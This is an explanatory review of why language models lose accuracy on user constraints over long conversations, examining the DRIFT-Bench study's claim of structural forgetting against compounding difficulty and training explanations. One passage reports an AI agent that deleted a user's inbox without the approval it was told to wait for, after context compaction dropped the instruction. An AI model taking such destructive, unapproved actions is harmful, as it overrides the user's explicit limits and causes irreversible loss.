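# Why language models lose accuracy as conversations lengthen: limited capacity or structural forgetting

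## The question and the explanations on offer

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to follow a user's requirements less reliably as a conversation grows longer. In a typical failure, a user planning a small conference might open with "Please keep Friday afternoon free, we lose the hall at noon." The assistant agrees to schedule nothing after noon on Friday. They then choose a keynote speaker, swap two workshops and find a caterer. About fifteen messages later, the user asks for the full timetable, and the assistant puts a panel discussion at three o'clock on Friday. "Didn't I say something about Friday?" the user writes. The assistant apologises, repeats the rule correctly and moves the panel.

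Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls as conversations lengthen, and the answer affects what to expect from better models. If limited capacity is the cause, larger models should lose less accuracy, and eventually almost none. Kawada (2026) introduced a test called DRIFT-Bench in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* and concluded instead that the decline is "structural rather than a capacity bottleneck". At least two other explanations fit neither description.

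### How a model reads a conversation

A chat model keeps no memory of the conversation between replies. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, calls each request to the model "independent and stateless". With each new message, the surrounding software resends the earlier ones, including the model's own replies, and the model answers from the whole transcript. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same process and defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a reply, including the reply itself. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and several of Anthropic's models have room for a million.

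So when the assistant draws up the timetable, the sentence about Friday is normally still in its input, word for word. "Forgetting" is an awkward term for this, because the assistant still has the rule but for some reason no longer follows it.

Exceptions arise when a history outgrows the window. Some chat applications then drop the oldest text first, while others replace the history with a summary, a step known as compaction. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told an AI agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval, but it deleted her inbox instead. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the size of the inbox had triggered compaction and that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost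 in Context Compaction*, ran a similar task 100 times. Their agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction.

No model, however large, can follow a rule that is missing from its input, although a better summariser would omit fewer rules. The dispute about scale mostly concerns the ordinary case, in which the input still contains the rule.

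### Terms

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. A reply's *depth* is how many turns into the conversation it comes. A *constraint* is a requirement the user states that later replies must respect until the user changes or withdraws it. A constraint the model has accepted is also a *commitment*. The Friday rule is a constraint, but a request to translate one paragraph is not, because it no longer applies once the model has translated the paragraph.

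*Constraint load* is the number of constraints in force at a given turn. It can stay at one for fifty turns or grow with every message, and much of the disagreement depends on that difference.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) defines *per-turn accuracy* as the share of replies at a given turn that satisfy every constraint in force. A timetable that meets nine requirements out of ten therefore counts as a failure, just like one that meets none. A *depth curve* plots per-turn accuracy against depth.

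*Scale* means the size of a model and the amount of computation used to train it. *Capability* also includes what a model gains from further training and from reasoning before it answers. A finding about one may not hold for the other.

### Four explanations

One explanation is a **capacity limit**, meaning that small models have too little of some ability needed to keep applying an old rule while answering a new question. On this view, the shortfall shrinks towards nothing as models become larger or more capable. A stronger model should start with higher accuracy and also lose less of it as the conversation lengthens. However, performance on ordinary one-message tasks may be a poor guide to this ability. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), the ranking of five models when each request came in one message did not match their ranking by how much they lost when the same details arrived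 over several turns.

**Structural forgetting** is the explanation that models lose earlier commitments because of how they process conversations, and that capability gains do not remove the problem. The mechanism usually proposed is attention, which a transformer (the network design behind nearly all of these models) uses to draw on earlier text. Each attention unit spreads a fixed total of weight over the tokens so far. If it spread the weight evenly, a 20-token rule would get a tenth of it in a 200-token transcript and a thousandth in a 20,000-token one. Trained models spread the weight far from evenly, but *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) hypothesizes that models drift from their opening instructions because attention to those instructions decays.

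Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, made the idea measurable by following two different prompts with the same text and recording how far the network's internal states still differ after *t* tokens. The difference shrinks roughly in proportion to *t*<sup>−α</sup>, where α is about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers of trained networks. After ten times as much text, between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the difference remains. The networks measured had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and no training on dialogue, and Xiang leaves open what happens in larger or dialogue-trained ones. If structural forgetting is the right explanation, the depth curve should fall at every model size, even when only a single rule is in force.

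Accuracy may fall because the task gets harder, even if the model forgets nothing. If a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *k* of them with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At *p* = 0.95, accuracy falls from 95% with one constraint to about 60% with ten. A better model, with *p* = 0.99, still falls from 99% to about 90%. A user who adds a requirement or two per message would therefore see accuracy fall turn after turn, even from a model with perfect recall.

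Accuracy also falls when many constraints appear in a single message, without any conversation. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to twelve constraints per message. The models met an individual constraint about 71% of the time when it stood alone, but about 41% of the time when it was one of eight. They met all eight together 5.7% of the time. This is well above the less than 0.1% expected if each constraint were met independently 41% of the time, presumably because the pooled figures mix very strong models with weak ones. Accuracy could fall more steeply in puzzles such as timetables, where each new requirement also rules out some of the arrangements that satisfied the earlier ones. If rising difficulty explains the decline, accuracy should depend on the number of requirements, and a longer conversation should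 not reduce it when that number stays constant and the tasks get no harder.

**Training habits.** Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it further on example exchanges, many of which are very short. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) counted the examples in two open collections and found that 95.5% of those in Tulu consist of one message and one reply, while 70% of those in SmolTalk are longer. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the openly published training recipes as mostly single-turn. A model trained this way might treat the latest message as the whole task. If so, a larger model trained on the same examples would do little better, while training on long conversations should reduce the loss of accuracy as conversations lengthen, even in a model of the same size.

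There is some evidence against this. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, found that models trained on single exchanges carried their skill over to several turns. But their tasks gave the model complete information, and solving a problem again after feedback is rather different from following an earlier instruction after the conversation has moved to another topic.

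These explanations can all be partly true of the same model. A capacity limit is also hard to separate from a habit learned in training, because any improvement from further training counts as a gain in capability. The useful question is whether general improvement is enough to fix the loss of accuracy or whether the model needs training on long conversations specifically.

### Two meanings of "structural"

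Calling the decline structural can mean that the architecture causes it, so any model with the same design will show it however developers train it. It can also mean only that making models larger has not removed it. This second claim is much weaker, because the decline could still come from training or from conversations getting harder as they go on. Large and small models may, for instance, learn from the same kind of examples. Comparing models of different sizes, as Kawada does, can support the weaker claim but cannot establish the stronger one.

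Even if the forgetting originates in the architecture, it may not be inevitable. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows mathematically that a transformer with random weights already favours the beginning and end of its input over the middle. Ordinary training does not remove this pattern, but Chowdhury calls it an architectural prior, "not an insurmountable mathematical limit", and leaves room for methods that overcome it. Xiang's measurements show that, beyond the first layers, trained networks lose the trace of their prompt faster than untrained networks of the same design, so training evidently changes the rate of loss.

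Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, use the word in yet another way. They locate the problem in the conversation itself, where users leave out information that the transcript doesn't supply elsewhere, so a larger model can only guess more confidently at what a typical user would want. This argument is reasonable for vague requests, but it hardly applies to the Friday rule, which the user stated in full.

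### Comparisons that would tell them apart

All four explanations were devised to account for a falling depth curve, so finding another such curve does little to help choose between them. To tell them apart, experiments have to change one thing at a time.

The easiest way to test whether accuracy falls because the task gets harder is to stop adding constraints. For example, a user sets one rule at the start and then asks fifty unrelated questions. If accuracy still falls, something other than rising difficulty must be the cause. Canaverde and colleagues designed their benchmark to allow this comparison. In some of its 50-turn conversations the constraints stay the same throughout, and in others they accumulate or replace one another.

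Researchers can also keep the final requirements the same and vary whether they arrive in one message or over many turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut complete instructions into fragments and had a simulated user reveal them one by one. They also gave models the same fragments as a single list, to check that the rewording was not to blame. Because the final requirements are the same, accuracy should be too if rising difficulty explains the decline. Lower accuracy over many turns would show that the conversation hurts performance, but not why, because the longer version contains more text and also the model's own earlier attempts. But in the coding benchmark *SWE-IF* (2025), models followed instructions better when they edited a program over several turns than when they wrote it in one go.

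In the conference example, the assistant's apology showed that it could repeat the rule it had just broken. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, separate recall from compliance by branching off a copy of the conversation and asking the model what the constraint was. A model that cannot answer has lost access to the information, but one that answers correctly and still breaks the rule has not forgotten it in the everyday sense. Structural forgetting remains a possible explanation in a looser sense, because the question directs the model back to the rule. The rule's influence may be too weak to shape a timetable but strong enough for the model to answer a direct question about it.

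As a conversation continues, the transcript gets longer and contains more of the model's own output, including its mistakes. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* reports interventions on this history that bear on which of the two changes lowers accuracy. Suppose someone replaces the model's old replies with better ones of similar length and leaves the user's messages alone. If attention to the rule fades simply because the transcript is longer, accuracy should barely change. A strong recovery would point to the content of the old replies, and perhaps to a habit of relying on them that training could weaken.

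The remaining comparison is of the same model before and after training on long conversations, with size and architecture unchanged. If accuracy fell less with length after training, that would refute the claim that the architecture makes the decline unavoidable, at least for the part that went away. A lack of improvement would prove less, since the training may have been the wrong kind. Graf and colleagues ran an experiment of this type. *StateWise* (2026) reports another, in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to keep an almost perfect record of the constraints in force but did not learn to obey them.

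## The DRIFT-Bench experiment and its claim that the decline is structural

Kawada built DRIFT-Bench to separate two ways a reply can go wrong late in a conversation. The record of the user's requirements can become inconsistent, or the reply can violate a record that is still correct. Most evaluations count both failures together. The claim about whether larger models forget less is broader than the question Kawada set out to answer, and it came from the benchmark's results.

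### The puzzles and the methods

The test set has 816 problems of three kinds. In logic grids, the model gives each of several people a colour, a pet and a profession, and no two people may share a value. In scheduling problems, it assigns starting slots and durations to activities such as "Testing" and "Design". In seating problems, it places six to eight people around a table. Each problem runs for 4 to 10 turns, about seven on average, and the user adds one to three constraints per turn. After every message, the model has to return a complete arrangement that satisfies every constraint so far. The number of constraints therefore rises as each conversation gets longer, and a ten-turn problem ends with 10 to 30 of them.

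The study checks each answer with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas has a solution. This is a strength because the scores don't depend on the opinion of a person or another model.

Kawada compared four ways of running each conversation. In the *direct* method, the model is instructed to track all earlier commitments and return only its solution. *Chain of thought* lets it reason first, in at most three short bullet points. In the *ledger* method, the model extracts the new constraints from each turn in a formal vocabulary. The software adds them to a running list, which it puts in the prompt with an instruction to treat the list as settled.

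*MUS-Repair* adds a check to the ledger. If the solver or the software finds a fault, the model receives a description of it and gets up to two more attempts. When the ledger has no solution, the description can include a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), a group of constraints that cannot all hold together but would be satisfiable if any one were dropped.

The experiment tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, all of which have openly downloadable weights. Each combination of model and method produced 5,672 graded turns, for a total of 90,752.

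### Contradiction and satisfiable drift

*L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the ledger at turn *t*, *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is the model's answer, and Φ(*A*<sub>*t*</sub>) is that answer translated into formulas. A *contradiction* occurs when *L*<sub>*t*</sub> has no solution. *Satisfiable drift* occurs when *L*<sub>*t*</sub> has a solution but *L*<sub>*t*</sub> together with Φ(*A*<sub>*t*</sub>) does not. In the conference example, a ledger that forbids Friday afternoon sessions and also requires a keynote on Friday at two is contradictory. If the ledger is satisfiable and forbids Friday afternoon sessions, but the model's timetable includes a panel on Friday at three, the result is satisfiable drift.

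One of the published transcripts, from Qwen3-8B, shows how the direct method and MUS-Repair handle a seating problem. Diana, Ruby, Tina, Noah, Charlie, Frank and Karen sit at a round table with seats numbered 1 to 7. In turn one, the user puts Karen in seat 3 and asks that Ruby not sit next to her. Both methods put Ruby in seat 5, which meets both conditions.

In turn two, the user says that Charlie must not sit next to Frank. The direct answer puts them in seats 6 and 7, which breaks the new rule, while MUS-Repair separates them. The user then asks for Karen and Noah to be at least one seat apart, and Tina and Frank at least two. The direct answer puts Frank in seat 8, which doesn't exist, while MUS-Repair succeeds again.

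The last message requires Frank to sit away from Ruby, Noah to sit away from Charlie, and Diana to take seat 6. The direct answer moves Karen to seat 4, which violates the instruction from turn one. This is the only one of the conversation's three direct-answer failures that looks like forgetting.

MUS-Repair also fails at turn four, but the reason given in the transcript is wrong. Ruby, in seat 5, is not next to Frank, in seat 1, because the neighbours of seat 1 at a seven-seat table are seats 2 and 7. The actual error is that, with Karen in seat 3, Ruby in 5 and Diana in 6, Tina, Noah and Charlie must fill seats 2, 4 and 7. That puts at least one of Tina and Charlie beside Frank, and earlier turns had ruled out both. If Karen has moved, the answer breaks the rule from turn one instead. Either way, the model broke an older commitment even though the ledger was in its prompt.

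### What the study found

For every model, MUS-Repair was the most accurate method, and its lead over the direct method was statistically significant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over all turns.

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Ledger | MUS-Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 27.9 | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 38.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 68.7 |
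| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1 | 53.9 | 50.0 | 62.7 |

Accuracy fell steeply as conversations lengthened. Under MUS-Repair, Qwen3-8B dropped from 72% at turn one to 6% at turn ten, and gpt-oss-120b from 93% to 40%. Kawada writes that higher capability "lifts the entire curve but does not flatten it". However, gpt-oss-120b kept a much larger fraction of its first-turn accuracy than Qwen3-8B did.

Drift accounted for 98.1% of the errors that remained after repair for Qwen3-32B and at least 99.9% for the other three models. Qwen3-8B gave 3,970 wrong answers under MUS-Repair, and the ledger had a solution in every case.

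### The case for a structural cause

A model that gets 93% of first turns right can evidently read the puzzle and produce a valid arrangement. Nine turns later it gets 40% right, on problems that still have a solution. Kawada finds that the mix of errors doesn't change between a model that averages 30% and one that averages 69%, and that the curve doesn't start to level out. If weak models failed because they lacked some ability that strong ones have, we would expect to see at least one of those changes.

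Outside help doesn't remove the problem. Under MUS-Repair, the model has a list of what it agreed to and gets more attempts when its answer conflicts with the list. When a conflict arose, Qwen3-8B still ended with a correct answer only 4% of the time. The best performer, gpt-oss-20b, did so 33% of the time.

Increasing model size also helps little within either family. Under the direct method, Qwen3-32B beats Qwen3-8B by 0.7 percentage points, and gpt-oss-120b beats gpt-oss-20b by 0.3. Kawada therefore calls the decline structural and writes that fixing it "will likely require architectural support beyond pure scaling".

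The paper extends the claim beyond puzzles, predicting that drift will also dominate in cases such as a travel assistant that confirms "no flights on Sunday" and later proposes a Sunday itinerary. Its reason is that forgetting is "a property of how language models process sequential context". The paper infers this from answers alone, since the study did not examine the models' internal workings. Elsewhere it attributes the same curves to rising difficulty, with the chance of breaking at least one constraint growing "combinatorially", and the experiment cannot separate this effect from forgetting.

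### Did the models forget?

The drift share is the main evidence for forgetting, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks. The benchmark generates problems whose true constraints can all be satisfied together at every turn. An accurate ledger therefore always has a solution, and a contradiction can arise only if the model miscopied a constraint into the ledger. If it copied them all correctly, any wrong arrangement counts as drift by definition. A program that ignored the conversation and seated everyone at random would also have a drift share close to 100% if someone else kept an accurate ledger for it.

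Models rarely contradicted themselves after repair, but three of the four rarely made copying mistakes serious enough to cause a contradiction before repair either. Over the whole MUS-Repair run, the solver flagged an unsatisfiable ledger once for Qwen3-8B, twice for gpt-oss-20b and four times for gpt-oss-120b. It did so 212 times for Qwen3-32B, which Kawada says extracted constraints aggressively.

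These counts also mean that the minimal unsatisfiable subsets can't explain why MUS-Repair works. For gpt-oss-20b, the method beats the plain ledger by 15 points, with at most two occasions to send such a subset. The model mostly received a notice that its answer conflicted with the ledger, without the constraint it had broken, and tried again. If such a notice and another attempt are enough to produce a correct answer, the model probably had the information it needed the first time and made a mistake in working out the arrangement. This holds for some of gpt-oss-20b's errors but is little evidence about Qwen3-8B, which rarely recovered.

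Some of the errors counted as drift began as formatting failures. At 416 turns, at least one of gpt-oss-120b's attempts produced text that the software could not read as an answer. Only 18.5% of these turns ended with a correct answer, leaving about 340 with a wrong one. The final tally contains no formatting errors, so nearly all of the 340 must be counted there as drift. Kawada writes that successful retries absorbed the formatting failures, but at most of these turns the retry can only have fixed the format, because the final answer was still wrong.

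The other two transcripts contain little that resembles forgetting. In a logic grid, the user asks in turn one that Finley's pet come before Drew's. Qwen3-8B, under the direct method, gives Finley a bird and Drew a dog. That would be right alphabetically, but the benchmark ranks pets in the order it lists them (cat, dog, bird, fish). The model has nothing to forget in the first turn, and it repeats the answer in turn three. When the user makes Drew the chef in turn four, the model leaves Finley as a chef too, which breaks the basic rule of one profession per person. It makes the same mistake in turn five.

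In the scheduling transcript, the direct answers lose marks from turn two onwards because they give several activities two slots instead of the one assumed in the benchmark. At turn four, the direct answer starts Testing and Design in the same slots as the MUS-Repair answer does. Only the direct answer fails, and the visible difference is that it gives Design two slots.

Across the three transcripts, the direct method gives eleven wrong answers, and the annotations label only one of them, Karen's move to seat 4, as drift. Three examples from the smallest model are no basis for an estimate, and some of the other ten answers may also break older rules. But the examples show how broad the category is. The formal definition doesn't depend on when the user stated the broken constraint, so it covers both a rule forgotten after nine turns and a rule misread a moment ago. Asking the model to restate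 its constraints would help distinguish the two, but DRIFT-Bench doesn't do that.

The ledger method provides a more direct test. If models fail because they can no longer access old constraints, listing those constraints again in the prompt should help a lot. Compared with the direct method, the ledger method lowered accuracy by 3.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.1 for gpt-oss-120b, and raised it by 2.5 for Qwen3-32B and 1.9 for gpt-oss-20b. Kawada suggests that the list, at up to 3,000 tokens, takes up space that a smaller model needs for reasoning. The larger models are unlikely to run short of space, because their context window holds 131,072 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The extra text could still distract them.

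One result does support forgetting, or at least a problem that a list can fix. Qwen3-32B gained little on average from the ledger, but its accuracy on scheduling rose from 41.1% to 56.9%, while its accuracy on logic grids fell from 35.6% to 24.0%. Restating the constraints evidently helped this model build timetables. It is unclear why the ledger hurt on logic grids, but the model tends to extract too much, which may have filled the list with constraints the user never stated.

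### A harder puzzle at every turn

In the seating transcript, the task itself quickly gets harder. There are 5,040 ways to put seven people in seven numbered seats, and 480 of them meet the user's constraints after turn one. If "at least two apart" means that at least one person sits between them, the number drops to 336 after turn two, 216 after turn three and 12 after turn four. The final message alone rules out about 94% of the remaining arrangements. Turn four would be much harder than turn one even for a model with the whole list of constraints in front of it.

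Results by type of puzzle fit this explanation better than they fit forgetting. Under MUS-Repair, gpt-oss-120b got 87.2% of scheduling turns right and 36.3% of seating turns. It is hard to see why a model would forget where Karen sits so much more readily than when Testing starts. Kawada attributes the gap to the constraints themselves, since a seating plan has to work all the way round the table while a schedule allows more local fixes. (The paper's remark that scheduling is consistently the easiest type doesn't hold for Qwen3-8B, which did better on logic grids.)

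Different models also tend to fail on the same turns. About 80% of gpt-oss-20b's errors under MUS-Repair are also errors for gpt-oss-120b, which is wrong on only 37% of turns overall. Some of this overlap must come from depth, since late turns are harder for all models. Kawada still takes the overlap as a sign that the difficulty is "intrinsic to the constraint structure", which fits poorly with the claim that the models forget.

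OpenAI tells developers to remove the reasoning behind a model's earlier replies from the transcript. If DRIFT-Bench's software followed this advice, gpt-oss received its previous arrangements at each turn but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to solve the larger puzzle more or less from scratch.

The obvious control would be to give a model all the constraints from a ten-turn problem in one message. None of the four methods does this, and Kawada does not list the omission as a limitation. Without this control, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 93% to 40% is due to conversation.

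The nearest substitute is *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), which gave models 1,000 logic grids with every clue in a single message. Accuracy fell sharply as the grids grew. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model, solved 22.5% of medium-sized puzzles, 1.5% of large ones and none of the largest. ZebraLogic increases difficulty by enlarging the grid, while DRIFT-Bench adds constraints to a grid of fixed size. Still, the accuracy curves are broadly similar, with stronger models scoring higher and nearly all models declining, even though ZebraLogic involves no conversation in which they could forget anything.

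### What four models can show about scale

Kawada acknowledges that the study covers only two model families and no closed frontier systems. The four models are also hard to rank by size. The study's Qwen models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token, while the gpt-oss models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only a few specialised parts of the network at a time. By OpenAI's figures, gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters per token, and gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion. Qwen3-32B is therefore the largest of the four by parameters used per token but only the second largest by total parameters.

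The big gap in the results is between model families, and size doesn't explain it. Under the direct method, gpt-oss-20b beats the larger Qwen3-32B by 23 points. Comparisons within a family are a fairer test of scale. The two gpt-oss models differ almost tenfold in training computation, yet under MUS-Repair the smaller one scores six points higher, mostly because of logic grids. The within-family comparisons support the modest claim that a larger model of the same type gained little on this benchmark. But there are only two such pairs, and if extra size barely improved accuracy on these puzzles, they can't show what would happen to the decline in a model that was much better at them.

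Reasoning before answering may account for much of the gap between model families. The gpt-oss models ran with their default reasoning settings. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode that is on by default but can be switched off, and Kawada does not report which setting the Qwen runs used. Almost none of the Qwen replies hit the length limit, which is consistent with short answers written without thinking but doesn't prove that the mode was off.

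Thinking greatly affects accuracy on this kind of puzzle. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-32B a ZebraLogic score of 88.8% with thinking and 29.2% without. If thinking was off, DRIFT-Bench compared two models that reason at length with two that don't, so its four curves are poor evidence about scale.

ZebraLogic also shows why a limit that larger models share may not be structural. Lin and colleagues found that the decline persisted "even with larger models", and Llama-3.1-405B solved 32.6% of the puzzles overall. They considered longer reasoning more promising than size, and OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, reached 81.0%. Within months, Qwen3-32B, which has less than a tenth of Llama's parameters, had passed o1's score with thinking turned on.

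DRIFT-Bench barely tests this route. Its chain-of-thought method allows only three short bullet points, and it ran the gpt-oss models at only one of their three reasoning settings. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b scores 37.1% at the lowest setting and 91.7% at the highest on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Running DRIFT-Bench at all three settings would show whether more reasoning slows the decline or only raises the initial accuracy.

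## What the shape of a falling accuracy curve can show

We need a measure of steepness to tell whether extra reasoning slows a decline in accuracy or only raises its starting point. Kawada's claim that higher capability lifts the curve without flattening it leaves open what counts as flatter. The definition matters because accuracy must stay between 0% and 100%, and a curve near either limit looks flat regardless of what the model remembers.

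### Four measures of steepness

The claim rests on how far accuracy fell under MUS-Repair between turns one and ten, from 72% to 6% for Qwen3-8B and from 93% to 40% for gpt-oss-120b. In the table below, only the retention ratios come from Kawada's paper. The other figures are new calculations from its published results. The last column gives the accuracy gpt-oss-120b would have had at turn ten, instead of 40%, if it had declined as fast as Qwen3-8B on each measure.

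| Measure | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b at Qwen3-8B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 66 | 53 | 27% |
| Retention ratio | 8.8% | 42.9% | 8% |
| Average logarithmic decline per turn | 0.27 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Fall in log-odds | 3.7 | 3.0 | 25% |

Measuring the drop in percentage points makes weak models look steady, because a model that starts at 20% can lose at most 20 points. The retention ratio, which is tenth-turn accuracy divided by first-turn accuracy, removes that advantage.

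The logarithmic decline, −ln(*R*)/9, spreads the retention ratio *R* evenly over the nine steps from turn one to turn ten. On average, Qwen3-8B lost about 24% of its remaining accuracy with each further turn and gpt-oss-120b about 9%. The logarithmic decline adds no information to *R*, but it allows comparisons between conversations of different lengths.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) for accuracy *a*. For gpt-oss-120b, the odds fell from 13 to 1 in favour to 3 to 2 against. For Qwen3-8B, they fell from about 5 to 2 in favour to 16 to 1 against. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, so a fall from 99% to 90% counts as much as a fall from 50% to 8%.

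The stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, has a less steep curve on all four measures, but it still lost more than half of its accuracy in nine turns. Kawada's claim therefore holds only if it means that the better model also declined a lot, not that the two models declined equally fast.

The log-odds gap is the least reliable of the four. Problems run for four to ten turns, and if all lengths are equally common, only about 117 of the 816 problems reach turn ten. If the two models' results are also independent, the gap between 3.7 and 3.0 is about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance.

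Under the direct method, the retention ratios were 5.1% for Qwen3-8B, 6.5% for Qwen3-32B, 23.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 30.2% for gpt-oss-120b. The larger model in each family kept slightly more of its accuracy, but the gap between families was much wider, as it was for overall accuracy. Across all four methods, the larger model had the better ratio in six of the eight comparisons within a family. The smaller model did better with chain of thought for Qwen (6.7% against 2.5%) and with MUS-Repair for gpt-oss (48.3% against 42.9%).

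### Decline without forgetting

Suppose again that a model has perfect recall and meets each constraint independently with probability *p*, regardless of the constraint's age or how many others are in force. If the user adds *m* constraints at every turn, accuracy is *p*<sup>*m*</sup> at turn one and *p*<sup>*mt*</sup> at turn *t*, which is first-turn accuracy raised to the power *t*.

If each constraint added a fixed probability of error, accuracy at turn ten would be 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or 48%, for gpt-oss-120b and 0.72<sup>10</sup>, or 4%, for Qwen3-8B. The observed accuracies were close to these, at 40% and 6%, though Kawada argues that the steepness of the decline suggests each new constraint "does not simply add a fixed probability of error". Declines about this steep can therefore arise without any forgetting.

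In this model, a higher start also means a flatter curve by most measures. The retention ratio at turn ten is first-turn accuracy to the ninth power, so it rises from 5% for a model that starts at 72% to 52% for one that starts at 93%. The number of points lost by turn ten, however, first rises with starting accuracy and then falls. A model that starts at 50% loses 50 points, one that starts at 77% loses 70, one that starts at 93% loses 45, and one that starts at 99% loses 9. A weak model could therefore become more reliable on every constraint and still show a steeper curve when plotted in the usual way.

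The match at turn ten does not prove that compounding is the cause. A first-turn accuracy rounded to 93% could be anywhere from 92.5% to 93.5%, which gives predictions from 46% to 51%. The small number of ten-turn problems is a larger source of uncertainty. There are about 117 of them, so the margin of error around the observed 40% is roughly nine points either way. The first-turn figure also covers problems of every length, not just those with ten turns.

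Accuracy over the whole run is a better check because it uses all 5,672 turns. If all lengths are equally common, compounding predicts 32% for Qwen3-8B, close to the observed 30.0%. For gpt-oss-120b it predicts 74%, well above the observed 62.7%. The stronger model must have lost accuracy in the middle turns faster than compounding predicts.

Mixing easy and hard puzzles cannot explain that shortfall, because it would raise accuracy on later turns. If a model got 100% of first turns right on half the puzzles and 86% on the other half, it would average 93%. Ten turns in, it would still get every easy puzzle right and 22% of the hard ones, for an average of 61%, compared with 48% if every puzzle had the same 93% success rate per turn. Something must make gpt-oss-120b's later turns harder than its earlier ones. Either forgetting or interactions between constraints would do that.

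The rules in a seating puzzle interact, even when the user only assigns people to seats. Of the 5,040 ways to seat seven people, one in seven puts Karen in seat 3, and one in 42 also puts Diana in seat 6. If the rules were independent, the second figure would be one in 49, but once Karen is seated, only six seats are left for Diana. Errors can also come in pairs, since swapping Karen and Diana breaks both rules.

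Counting arrangements measures how hard the task is for a guesser, but a model that reads the rules can copy a fixed seat into its answer, and each fixed seat leaves fewer people to place. Rules about neighbours are harder, because moving Frank away from Ruby may put him beside Tina, which an earlier message ruled out. With such rules, the chance of satisfying one depends on the others in force, so the constant *p* in the formula no longer describes the task.

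### How far small gains in reliability reach

Compounding also shows how much a better model stands to gain. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round and ask how long a task can get before the chance of completing it without an error drops to some level *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *H* successes in a row is *p*<sup>*H*</sup>. Setting this equal to *s* and solving gives

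*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

When *s* is one half, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. If the user wants a 90% chance of success, the lengths fall to about 10 and 105 steps, but the ratio is still about ten.

When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is close to −(1 − *p*), so the length is inversely proportional to the error rate. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% removes nine tenths of the errors and multiplies the length by ten. Raising it by the same 0.9 points from 60% removes about a fortieth of the errors and adds 3% to a length of less than one and a half steps. Small gains therefore increase the length greatly only for models that are already reliable. Sinha and colleagues place the start of the sharp growth at about 80% accuracy per step.

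They use this to argue that progress can look slower than it is. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length, and another quarter of a point doubles it again. On a test of single steps, those gains would look like diminishing returns.

The steps can also be turns that add new constraints, as in DRIFT-Bench, provided the same assumptions hold. A model with 72% first-turn accuracy should then drop below half after about two turns, and one with 93% after about nine and a half. A model with 99% would still have 90% accuracy at turn ten, and one with 99.9% would have 99%. Both curves would look almost flat on a ten-turn benchmark because the test would end before most of the decline. In a 100-turn test, the 99% model would fall below half by turn 69.

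A falling curve is hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the model is at the start. If errors only compound from turn to turn, improving the model flattens the curve over any given length but never removes the decline. A structural loss should persist even in models that almost never fail on the first turn. To test for a structural loss, researchers would have to compare models with first-turn accuracies of 99% or more, or at least match models on first-turn accuracy and see whether their curves diverge.

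The formula assumes that accuracy per step is constant, that the steps are independent, and that one error ruins the whole task. Real models break these assumptions. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, and in their own experiments, in which models kept a running sum, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A model can also recover from an error during a conversation. DRIFT-Bench grades each reply separately, so a model that put Karen in the wrong seat at turn four can still get turn five right.

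### Many instructions in one message

When all the instructions come in one message, any decline must come from their number or the way they combine.

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) kept each writing task the same and added one to ten compatible instructions. The share of individual instructions that models followed fell only a little, but the share of replies that followed all of them dropped sharply, roughly as expected when small failure rates compound across instructions. The decline was regular enough that a regression on the number of instructions, fitted to results for up to nine, predicted accuracy at ten with an average error of three percentage points.

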